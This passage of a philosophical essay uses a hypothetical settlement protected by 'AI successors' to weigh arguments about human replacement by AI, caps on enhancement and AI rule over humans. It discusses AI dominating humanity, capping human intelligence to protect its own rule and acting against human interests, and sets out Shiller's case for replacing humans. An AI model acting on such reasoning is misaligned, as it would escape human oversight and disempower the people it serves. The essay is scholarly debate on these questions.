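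Her own explanation comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which separates objective from subjective value. Objectively, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity would end if uploads or AI replaced humans, even if machines could do everything humans can.

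This meets the burden only in part. It gives people living now a good reason to refuse to be replaced, and that reason doesn't have to hold from an impartial point of view. It has less force when the people whose feelings count have all chosen to upload. If all fifty thousand residents of the settlement upload and afterwards regard one another as kin, no one there minds that the bodies are gone. Finneron-Burns could say that people elsewhere, or the founders long ago, would have minded. But then the outcome is bad only from those people's point of view, not from the uploads'.

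Finneron-Burns's definition also doesn't address the founder, who never uploaded and whose body changed a piece at a time. She criticises the dictionary definition because it doesn't specify how many people make up humanity, but one could ask her how much of a body has to be human. Parfit's reasoning suggests that any exact answer would be arbitrary. Her verdict is clear once no human body is left, but vague for much of the time before that.

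Finneron-Burns ends by noting that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict. Universal uploading might be an extreme example. If uploading preserves the person, it could give everyone a longer and happier life and still, on her definition, end humanity. Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members survive.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

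The built mind so far has asked only for a place beside the founder. Someone could argue on its behalf that humans should give up their place to minds like it. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), does so on the assumption that we will be able to build minds that match ours in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices and infirmities. The argument runs like this:

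1. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are finite, so what sustains humans could sustain such beings instead.
4. Humans could die out gradually and in comfort, at little cost to those alive at the time.
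5. Therefore, we should bring about our own extinction and give the resources to artificial beings.

Under Rueda's principle, humanity itself should turn into something better, but Shiller's successors need not have human ancestors. Shiller holds that nobody may force replacement on people who object and that nobody need commit suicide, and he does not call for preventing people from having children. The human population could shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have artificial beings for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent" thing for our species to do and leaves open whether it is a duty.

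Shiller defends the first step by starting from a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our choice. He doubts that we can hold this view and deny that we should also make the future better. Different choices bring different people into existence, so neither lowering nor raising future well-being changes how well off any particular person is, and he sees no reason to treat the two differently. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects far in the future, and that we could never justify any of these policies if future benefits counted for nothing.

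The last point proves less than he needs. It shows that future benefits have enough weight to make up for harms that come with them. Someone can accept that and still think that we may decline to provide a benefit when providing it would end our own kind.

The fourth step also requires a larger sacrifice than it seems to. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, written in 2001 and revised in 2005, Bostrom holds, like Shiller, that the material a mind is made of is morally irrelevant. But he distinguishes people who exist from those who will exist only if we create them, and says that the interests of existing people should guide what we create. Many existing people want humanity to continue. Shiller compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Even if it is a bias, disappointing it would be a loss to billions of people. Shiller would have to say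 that this loss is small next to an endless series of excellent lives, and his argument would then require a large sacrifice instead of a small one.

Shiller considers the objection that humans could improve themselves instead of being replaced. He answers that building good minds from scratch will probably be easier than repairing ours, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. Neither answer applies to the founder, whose mind is already as good as the built mind next door and who no longer eats. If the two are equally happy and need the same resources to run, replacing her with another built mind would gain nothing. Shiller's argument therefore gives much less reason to replace her than to replace her unenhanced neighbours, and a community that followed it could reach much the same future by uploading everyone.

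He would not necessarily abolish the settlement either. To people who think humans add to the world's diversity, he replies that we could keep a "token number" of them in small communities. Fifty thousand people with a guaranteed supply of energy could be such a token. But the AI successors would then be keeping them for variety and could drop them for something more varied, so the residents would have no claim to be kept.

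Shiller recognises that many readers will take the argument as a reductio, a proof that one of its assumptions is wrong. He suggests three they might reject: that we could create artificial minds and know that we had, that nothing about us is irreplaceable, and that we owe a good deal to future generations. Most writers who oppose successionism reject the second assumption.

### Successors as a last resort

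Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a more cautious proposal in 2024. They thought that if extinction were already coming, for instance through runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic, it would be better to create silicon-based successors that carried on as much as possible of what is valuable in human beings than to do nothing. Erler describes this as an insurance policy.

Erler worries that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI. The policy might also fail if AI were the cause, because a hostile superintelligence could stop anyone from creating the successors. A friendly AI strong enough to prevent that interference could presumably prevent the extinction too. Still, he grants that planning only for success would be irresponsible.

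Erler mainly asks what the successors would be worth if they were not conscious. He allows that they might still be psychologically continuous with us, since some philosophers think a system could have beliefs, desires and memories without any experience. We could then "survive" human extinction as unconscious machines, and might go on acquiring knowledge and finishing our projects. Erler doubts that this would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who played the piano superbly. A world of systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, making unprecedented advances in their fields with nobody aware of it, doesn't seem valuable to him either. So he thinks Lavazza and Vilaça's reasoning is best read as a case for conscious successors.

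In the settlement, a successor of this kind would be more like the beneficiary of a life insurance policy than the person insured. If a disease were about to kill every resident, and in the last month they built a conscious mind from their archive, that mind would save something they cared about. But the AI successors could not cite it as evidence that they had kept the people alive. Panickssery, who opposes choosing replacement, also thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly certain.

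### Successionists and their critics

The argument also goes on outside academic philosophy. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, writes that the idea of replacing our species with AI has become very popular in Silicon Valley over the past decade. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. He wants artificial general intelligence to aim at a being so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, holds that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free. Torres also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said that he would "ultimately" sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about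 godlike minds that cared for one another and enjoyed life. Unlike Page, Yudkowsky is best known for warning that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, and his remark is about a forced choice.

Torres calls these views pro-extinctionist and repeats a charge made against transhumanists in 2023, that supporters hide this behind a broad definition of humanity. The charge doesn't fit Shiller, whose abstract discusses engineering our extinction, and Faggella is mostly open about his position too.

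*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay from October 2025, attributes the view's appeal to the position of people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could be disastrous but work on it anyway, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as good. If the machines are our rightful heirs, building them is noble. This may explain why some builders hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is mistaken. Successionists explain their critics in a similar way. Shiller, for example, describes them as creatures attached to their own existence.

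Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views on extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, the state itself would also be bad, because it would end happiness, art, science or unfinished projects. On pro-extinctionist views, the state would be better than our continued existence, although nearly all supporters of these views condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

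On equivalence views, there is nothing wrong with the gradual and voluntary replacement that Shiller proposes. On further-loss views, the judgment depends on whether the built minds carry on what would otherwise be lost, and if those minds are just like the founder, they seem to carry on most of it. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and so has little ground for calling the extinction Shiller proposes bad if it went as Shiller describes. Torres has better grounds for doubting that powerful people would wait for everyone's consent.

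In a footnote to *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) rejects the label "digital eugenics", which Torres applies to Lavazza and Vilaça's article. He quotes Torres's description of digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology, and replies that he and Lavazza never wanted that and discussed only what to do if extinction were imminent and irreversible. He also complains that Torres reviews little of the literature, reduces transhumanism to two texts by Bostrom and relies on imagined scenarios.

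Vilaça is right about the label, because planning for a death is not the same as wishing for it. But he does not refute Torres's most useful observation, that two people can agree to prevent human extinction and mean opposite things by it. He even mentions the different ideas of what it means to be human as one of the paper's interesting points.

One commenter on Panickssery's post suggested a truce in which people with ordinary values would have everything within a billion light years of us, and transhumanists everything beyond. If we can reach about ten billion light years, as a second commenter estimated, the first group would get roughly a thousandth of the reachable volume, which still contains a huge number of galaxies. Another reader answered that some disagreements can't be settled by dividing territory. A person who thinks it wrong to create suffering minds anywhere will still object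 if it happens far away.

### Fulfilled or extinguished

Suppose everyone in the settlement has changed as the founder did, so that every resident began as a human or descends from one, and none can be distinguished from a built mind.

The best argument that the claim is fulfilled relies on the residents' past and needs no broad definition of humanity. The AI successors promised certain people, and those who came from them, that they could go on living and developing as they chose. The residents are those people, and they are alive and have developed without being forced. The promise is still kept even though some newly built minds are just like them, just as a woman who has received her pension is not cheated when she meets her double.

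The best argument that the claim has ended is that humans needed a guarantee because they were weaker than the AI successors and a different kind of being. What kind of being someone is depends on what she is like now, and the residents now have no feature that the AI successors lack. So if the AI successors are not humanity, neither are the residents. The residents keep the rights that any such mind has, including the right not to be killed, but no one still holds the special claim. On this view, the claim has ended without anyone breaking a promise, much as a guardian's duties end when the child grows up.

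The two cases differ only if a mind's origin can by itself keep it within humanity. If it can, the founder belongs to humanity and the mind next door does not, unless the residents adopt it. If only present qualities count, either both belong or neither does. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include both and Finneron-Burns's excludes both, so the inspector could not use any of them to favor the founder.

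Both answers have an uncomfortable consequence. If origin determines who belongs to humanity, then a being with no human body and hardly any human memories belongs, while a mind brought up on everything humans ever wrote does not. If present qualities determine it, then people lose a guarantee of free development by developing too far.

The second consequence seems to me a worse reading of this promise, since the AI successors made it to people they expected to change. The comparison with a guardian doesn't help much either, because a guardian's duties are meant to end, whereas the AI successors promised land and energy for as long as humanity likes. The premise about origin is much weaker if the claim belongs to the species, because a species can have descendants without surviving in them.

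## Limits on enhancement set by humans

People who want *Homo sapiens* to survive, and not only to leave descendants, could agree among themselves on a cap, an enforced upper limit on how far humans may enhance, copy or upload themselves. The settlement's founders did not include a cap in their guarantee. The nearest precedents are the limits many real governments have placed on changes to genes that children would inherit, and a stricter, worldwide version that three lawyers once drafted.

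### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe (1997), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, concluded its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine in Oviedo, Spain, and it came into force in December 1999. According to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*, the convention is the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine. Europe Watchdog's *Human Rights and Biomedicine* describes its purpose as protecting people's dignity both as individuals and as members of the human species.

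Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention allows changes to human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The first condition bars an adult from having her genes edited to improve a healthy memory, even if she will never have children. The second bars parents from having a child from an edited embryo, even to spare the child a fatal illness. Because the second condition refers to the aim, it doesn't seem to forbid a cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm.

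A committee re-examined Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and left the text unchanged, but the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) added some clarifications. Researchers may modify embryos, eggs and sperm in the laboratory if an ethics body approves, but nobody may use them to have a child. Accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification, define what counts as a disease. The line between treatment and enhancement therefore depends on a list that doctors revise. If the list one day included ordinary ageing, editing an adult's genes to stop ageing might become lawful without any change to the treaty.

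In the settlement, Article 13 would have stopped both the first parents, who edited embryos to prevent inherited disease, and the later ones who wanted cleverer children. It would not have stopped brain implants, scanning or gradual replacement, even of the founder's whole brain, because none of these modifies a genome.

The convention binds only the states that have ratified it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) counted 29. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) records that Armenia ratified it in October 2025, which would make 30 if no other state had joined or left since the earlier count. Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined, but both prohibit heritable editing in their own law, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* points out. National laws cover many more countries than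 the treaty does. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports them in 70.

In 2026 Article 13 is still in force, unchanged, but one of the reasons for such bans is weakening. Scientists have long agreed that editing embryos for pregnancy is too dangerous, partly because the usual tool can make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. Hunt describes two new studies in which scientists edited human embryos with a more precise method. Amander Clark, a biologist who took no part in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter, but now thinks it might one day treat disease. If scientists overcome the serious obstacles that remain, couples who carry a fatal disease will ask why the law still forbids editing, and governments will need a reason other than danger to the child. The Council of Europe says it worries that people will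 misuse their growing control over human characteristics. That is a good reason to restrict enhancement, but less obviously a reason to forbid parents from removing a fatal mutation.

### The treaty that Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a worldwide ban on starting a pregnancy by cloning, or with embryos, eggs or sperm that carry an intentional heritable change. States would enact the ban by joining a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", and none could exempt itself from part of the text. The draft is narrower than Article 13 in one respect, since it leaves adults free to alter their own genes.

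They argue that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign the species. Only a body that represented everyone on Earth could approve such a change, and the only current candidate is the United Nations. A ban would also shift the burden of proof, because people who wanted to proceed would first have to get the law changed. They think the danger to the children justifies the treaty by itself, but they add an argument that they believe others have neglected:

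1. If scientists learn to make "better" children by cloning and modification, a new species or subspecies of humans will emerge.
2. Its members will probably look down on unaltered humans and see them as fit for slavery or slaughter.
3. Unaltered humans may foresee this and kill the altered ones first.
4. The experiments therefore carry a predictable risk of genocide, and an international treaty should prohibit them.

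They call such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They largely dismiss the hope that everyone might receive the improvements, because fewer than one person in ten had access to modern medical care when they wrote.

In this argument, part of the danger comes from unaltered humans. The draft's preamble also expresses concern that altered people would lose their rights. When a majority might persecute a minority, we usually think the law should protect the minority, not stop its children from being born. Annas and his colleagues could answer that this minority would be too strong for the law to restrain, but their argument would then depend on the second step.

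Bostrom replies to them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He argues that every society contains groups that might decide to enslave or kill their neighbours, and that modern societies prevent this with laws and institutions that work even though citizens differ greatly in ability. For example, the tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't. He also doubts that two separate species would appear. He expects a continuous range of people, from the unenhanced to the greatly enhanced, with no clear line along which they could split into opposing armies. He accepts that discrimination for or against enhanced people could become serious, but thinks social problems call for social remedies. He also wants a concept of dignity broad enough to include posthumans.

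This is a good answer to the idea that any large difference in power ends in massacre, but it is weaker when the difference is radical. Tall people cannot outwit the courts, but people who thought a thousand times faster than the police would obey the law only if they chose to. The continuous range would also split into separate groups if some families' chromosomes changed too much for them to have children with their neighbours, or if a group like Bernal's scientists left for space.

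If greater ability would make posthumans likely to enslave ordinary people, as in the argument about genocide, it would be at least as worrying in AI successors, and the draft treaty does nothing to restrain them. Once AI successors exist, the treaty would only ensure that no one born human could grow up to match them.

### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, defends a limit on different grounds. He first criticises the view that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already led from simple replicators to conscious minds. Even if life had failed on 99.9% of the planets where it began, we would still find ourselves on one where it had succeeded, so our history is poor evidence about the odds. And even if progress so far was nearly inevitable, whatever drove it might stop favouring the things we care about.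 He gives two examples of how this could happen even as life became more complex.

The "Mindless Outsourcers" are uploads who can buy mental services from one another. Instead of knowing arithmetic, an upload can rent an arithmetic module when she does her accounts. She then rents a language module to express her thoughts and an executive module to make her decisions. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy might consist of specialised modules trading with one another, with no conscious beings left to benefit from its wealth and advanced technology.

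In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but lose everything that makes their lives worth living. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But in an economy of copied workers, the minds that spread fastest might be those that did repetitive work without pause.

Humans have competed for a long time and still dance and tell jokes, which Bostrom attributes to a temporary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved under different conditions, so hardly any man tries to maximise his descendants by donating to every sperm bank he can find. Human reproduction is also slow, so for two centuries economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Uploads, however, could double their numbers in days. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional only to the square of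 the time elapsed, and a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow them.

Another objection is that play might survive because it signals fitness, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads need not mate. An auditor could inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than a display. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

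In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares the process to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, having lost every part that reproduction in the dish did not require. Sotala thinks technology will likewise loosen the constraints that make human traits useful. The comparison shows how fast selection can strip away parts that have stopped being useful, but it doesn't show that consciousness or friendship will stop being useful.

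### Why restraint by some would fail

Suppose competition leads by default to one of Bostrom's scenarios. He first rejects the idea that the winners deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

Voluntary restraint doesn't help even if nearly everyone keeps to it, because selection favours whoever doesn't. Suppose 999 of 1,000 uploads agree not to multiply and to keep some time for music, but the last one refuses and doubles her numbers every year. After ten years there are 1,024 of her, more than all the others together, and her copies share her preferences.

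People might try to stop such minds from arising. Uploads could check each copy against its original to avoid random errors, but learning, enhancement and combining modules would still produce new kinds of mind. Preventing these would require a society in which nobody could experiment, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no ethical way to remove them.

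The remaining option is to change what competition rewards. Society could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds that enjoy their lives, which Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents". It might also ban the most dangerous kinds of mind. He doesn't think a free market would do this by itself, for three reasons. Powerful competitors might steal from eudaemonic agents or manipulate the law against them. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, would change their values over time. And even if a million people all wanted worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

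A single country that collected the tax and subsidised leisure would grow more slowly than rivals that did not, so the same competition would resume between countries. If two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows at 3% a year while the other subsidises leisure and grows at 2%, the slower power holds about 27% of their combined wealth after a century and about 2% after four centuries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

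Gregory Stock, a defender of genetic enhancement, made much the same point against treaties like the 2002 draft, arguing that every nation would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market, as Annas and his colleagues report. Nations struggled even to negotiate a treaty. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend talks on a treaty against human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The bans on heritable editing have lasted longer, but they have so far cost the countries that adopted them little, because nobody can edit embryos safely. We can therefore learn little from these bans about whether a country would keep a limit that made it poorer each year than its neighbours.

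### Assumptions about competition

Bostrom's conclusion depends on several assumptions, which he partly acknowledges:

- Consciousness and enjoyment make a mind less competitive.
- Some minds will give them up, and will pass that preference on.
- Competition continues long enough for small advantages to add up.
- Minds that fall behind lose what they have, or a shrinking share is itself a disaster.
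- Only a singleton could make every competitor accept the cost of restraint.

He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition works against worthwhile lives. The most efficient mind might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because modules that had to work closely together might need to be built for one another. In that case the outsourcers would have no advantage.

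The assumption about falling behind combines two different outcomes, having a smaller share and being worse off. In the example of the two powers, the slower one ends with 2% of the wealth but is about 2,750 times richer than when it started. If its borders are secure, its people have lost nothing. Bostrom doubts that the borders could stay secure for ever. He adds that the faster power would waste resources that could have supported worthwhile lives, which matters to someone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible. The settlement's residents asked only for land, energy and freedom to develop, so they could be content with a tiny share as long as the AI successors kept protecting it.

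The assumption that only a singleton could enforce such limits is partly true by definition. If a moral code that enforces itself counts as a singleton, so does almost any arrangement that reliably restrains everyone. This makes the conclusion easier to accept but less useful for deciding which institutions to build. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail but gives no particular reason. Bostrom himself warns, more usefully, that creating a singleton might reduce some risks while raising the risk of a worldwide oppressive regime that nobody could remove.

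### Protecting human nature or protecting worthwhile lives

These limits would apply to different people, as a few cases show:

| What someone does | Article 13 | The 2002 draft treaty | Bostrom's singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents edit an embryo to prevent a fatal disease | Forbidden | Forbidden | No objection |
| A woman edits her own genes to improve her memory | Forbidden | Not covered | No objection |
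| A couple have a child by cloning | Not covered (a separate protocol forbids it) | Forbidden | No objection |
| An upload rents modules to do all her thinking, then multiplies | Not covered | Not covered | Taxed or forbidden |
| An AI successor does the same | Not covered | Not covered | Taxed or forbidden |

The treaties protect human nature, or at least its genetic part. *Heritable human genome editing* calls it the traditional view that international human rights law protects the integrity of the human genome. Annas and his colleagues argue that human rights rest on our common humanity, so changing the species threatens the foundation of those rights. But if Buchanan is right that the status of persons depends on being able to give and respond to reasons, editing a child does not weaken that foundation. The case for protecting human nature is stronger if humanity's claim belongs to the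 species. The residents would then have a reason to stay recognisably human whether or not change would be good for them.

Bostrom's limit would not protect the human species as such, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Under his singleton, every resident could change as much as the founder did, as long as the resulting minds still had lives worth living.

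For the same reason, his limit has to bind AI successors too. They compete for the same energy and land, and an AI successor that gave up consciousness to work faster would threaten worthwhile lives as an upload would. A rule that restrained only humans would fail just as a promise among 1,000 uploads fails if one of them breaks it.

Bostrom's tax would be much harder to administer than the treaties. An inspector can find out whether a clinic has used an edited embryo, but she could not tell whether an upload who has outsourced most of her thinking is still conscious. Someone would also have to decide which lives are worthwhile. Bostrom's examples are human pleasures such as games, food and friendship, and tax collectors who followed that list could penalise good posthuman lives they didn't understand.

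The treaties are also easier to change than a singleton's constitution. Parties to the Oviedo Convention can re-examine Article 13, as they began doing in 2020, and a later generation could repeal it. A singleton has to prevent internal challenges from overturning its constitution, or competition could resume. Bostrom thinks a singleton could still be small and leave room for experiment, but its founders' mistakes about what makes a good life would be difficult to correct.

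The settlement could adopt a ban like Article 13 by its own vote, and opponents could campaign to repeal it. Bostrom's limit would also require the AI successors' agreement, because they run most of the world and would have to accept the same taxes and prohibitions.

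## A limit on human enhancement set by AI successors

The settlement's residents could repeal a cap they had voted for, but not one the AI successors imposed on them. Suppose that in the year 150 the successors announce that no human may become more than ten times as intelligent as the cleverest unenhanced person. The successors are a thousand times as intelligent as that person, and they announce no limit for themselves. They will continue to supply land and energy.

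Hardly anyone has written about AI successors limiting human enhancement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues that people should close the gates to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which would limit AI rather than humans. Other writers ask whether a superior AI could rule humans without wronging them, but not whether it could justly stop them from catching up. The three caps distinguished here, the tests applied to them and the dilemma about who counts as human therefore have no published source. The philosophers whose principles supply the tests did not discuss such a cap, so applying their arguments to one goes beyond what they claimed.

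### Three caps and five reasons

A cap on general intelligence would limit how well anyone of human origin could think, whatever they used their intelligence for. A cap on copying and resource use would limit how many copies of herself a person could run and how much energy, land and computing power she could use. A cap on dangerous abilities would forbid only specific ones, such as designing a plague or breaking into the machines that other minds run on.

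A cap on resources can in practice act as a cap on intelligence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that superintelligent AIs will probably let humanity survive in comfort on a tiny share of the available matter, because this would take almost none of their resources. It adds that humans would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe. But a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so individual humans could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs.

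If each resident receives 1,000 units of energy a year and a mind at the AI successors' level needs two million, no resident can reach that level alone, but two thousand could pool their energy to support one such mind. If the AI successors also banned pooling, they would cap residents' intelligence without mentioning it in the rule, and the inspector might read the whole rule without noticing the cap.

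The AI successors could give five reasons for a cap, and three of them support some caps better than others:

| Reason | Cap on general intelligence | Cap on copying and resource use | Cap on dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm to others | Only if no law could restrain a more intelligent person | Yes, if copies take what others need to live | Yes |
| Fair shares | Only if extra intelligence uses extra resources | Yes, if the AI successors limit themselves too | No |
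| The humans' own good | Not for informed adults | Not for informed adults | Not for informed adults |
| Preserving humanity as a kind | Only for people who want to stay as they are | Very little | Very little |
| Protecting the successors' rule | Only if their rule protects everyone | Only if their rule protects everyone | Only if their rule protects everyone |

### Preventing harm to others

In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the only good reason for using power over an adult against her will is to prevent harm to others. A cap on dangerous abilities fits this harm principle well, because a plague kills people who had no part in designing it. Mill might still have preferred something milder than a ban, since he thought shops should be free to sell poison, which has innocent uses, as long as they recorded who bought it and why.

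Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk about machine intelligence, suggests a similar rule for minds. Just as drivers need a licence, any mind, organic or artificial, should need one for abilities as dangerous as a car. Only accountable democratic governments should control abilities as dangerous as a bomb.

Intelligence is harder to bring under Mill's principle, because most of what people do with it is harmless. An enhanced resident might win every chess match and get every good job in the settlement, but Mill didn't think the other residents' losses would justify interference. He recognized that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and thought society should step in only if they won by force, fraud or treachery.

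The AI successors could also regulate what highly intelligent people do without limiting how intelligent anyone becomes. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds use humans as pawns, and includes an imagined reply from a fan that a better society would have laws against big Minds interfering with small ones without consent. Such a law would protect unenhanced residents from enhanced ones, and both from the AI successors, while still letting anyone become more intelligent. The case for an intelligence cap depends on whether anyone could enforce this law against the most intelligent.

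Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the chooser, and parents who edit an embryo are choosing for someone else. The AI successors could therefore forbid edits that are likely to injure the child, as governments forbid dangerous medical experiments on children. This reasoning would not justify stopping parents from having a very intelligent child.

### Fair shares

Someone who copies herself without limit can leave her neighbours with hardly any votes or energy, so fairness supports some cap on copying. Shulman and Bostrom would ask whether we would accept the same limit on ourselves, and AI successors who cap human copying should ask this too. If they copy their own minds whenever they have work to do, using energy that humans could have had, fairness isn't their reason for the cap.

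Fairness is a weak reason to cap intelligence, because a resident who learns to think better on the energy she already receives takes nothing from anyone. Shulman and Bostrom report Agar's argument that humans have reason to oppose creating posthumans, since beings with higher status, more power or more capacity for well-being could have a dominant claim to scarce resources. The AI successors might argue that they have the same reason to oppose enhanced humans.

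As Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone could defend Agar's position with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, nobody has a duty to create posthumans, and people have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. But the founder already exists, so if enhancement would make her happier, the slogan is a reason to allow it. To justify a limit, the AI successors would have to show that her enhancement would harm them more than it would benefit her, which is hard to believe when they hold nearly everything.

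### The humans' own good

The AI successors might agree with Agar that radical enhancement would cut the founder off from what she loves, and forbid it for her own protection. Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel her. The standard objections to paternalism are that people usually know their own lives better than officials do, that making one's own choices has value even when they turn out badly, and that people with the power to protect others tend to misuse it.

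AI successors could fairly say that the objection about knowledge doesn't apply to them, since they might predict the founder's regrets more accurately than she could, just as a doctor can predict what smoking will do to a patient. But the value of choosing for oneself doesn't depend on being the best judge. *What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay about superintelligence, notes that people are happier when they steer their own lives. A superintelligence that steered their lives perfectly would therefore take away some of the good it was trying to secure.

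Mill argues that an officer may stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill thinks that once the person knows the danger, he should be free to take the risk. In the same way, the AI successors could make the founder wait a year before an irreversible upgrade and show her how similar people felt after theirs. If she still wanted it, they should let her go ahead.

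Mill excluded children from his harm principle, along with peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought a despot might rule as long as the aim was their improvement. The AI successors might put humans in the same class. Europeans abused this exception in their colonies, which is a reason to distrust any superior power that invokes it. But even if the exception is accepted, it would allow the AI successors to rule humans only in order to improve them, and a cap on human intelligence would prevent that improvement.

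### Preserving humanity as a kind

AI successors might value *Homo sapiens* as people now value rare animals. Shulman and Bostrom defend privileges for humans in a world of digital minds, noting that most people accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

The British royal family is the most useful comparison because its members can leave, as Edward VIII did when he gave up the throne in 1936. The AI successors could similarly set aside land where people lived without enhancement and pay them generously to stay. Residents who liked their lives as they were would have a secure home, and the others would be free to choose enhancement.

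A limit on enhancement would be needed to preserve the human species only if too few people wanted to remain human. The AI successors would then be keeping people human against their will. Even if they owed this to the species rather than to its members, that duty seems too weak to justify making people's whole lives worse than they wanted, because a species, unlike the people held back, cannot complain, suffer or ask for anything. The AI successors should instead rely on persuasion and payment to keep enough people human, and accept that the species might end if these failed.

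### Protecting the successors' rule

The remaining reason for a limit is that highly enhanced humans might one day challenge the AI successors. If the successors keep the peace, they could argue that protecting their own position protects everyone. Human governments also argue this, sometimes correctly.

According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, however, a ruler can take away people's freedom without ever mistreating them. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects have no control over it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recounts Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment.

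By this standard the residents were already unfree before the year 150, because they depended on a guarantee that the AI successors could have broken. The cap makes their position worse by closing the main way out of it. Someone allowed to become as capable as her rulers might one day hold them to account, or at least negotiate with them. Hughes urged people to pursue enhancement aggressively for a similar reason, to give them a competitive chance against machine minds. The cap would remove that chance for as long as it lasted.

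Luck thinks that domination can sometimes be right. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that has built a superintelligence or soon will. Humanity then destroys or dominates all other sentient life, unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons.

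This is a persuasive argument for stopping an attack, but it doesn't support a cap on enhancement. In Luck's story, the superintelligence helps people transform themselves for ever and intervenes only when they plan a massacre. The AI successors could likewise interfere only when a resident was about to harm someone, however intelligent she had become. Luck also compares domination by a superintelligence with the power of parents over their children. But parents normally expect their children to become their equals, and it would be very strange for them to use their power to prevent it.

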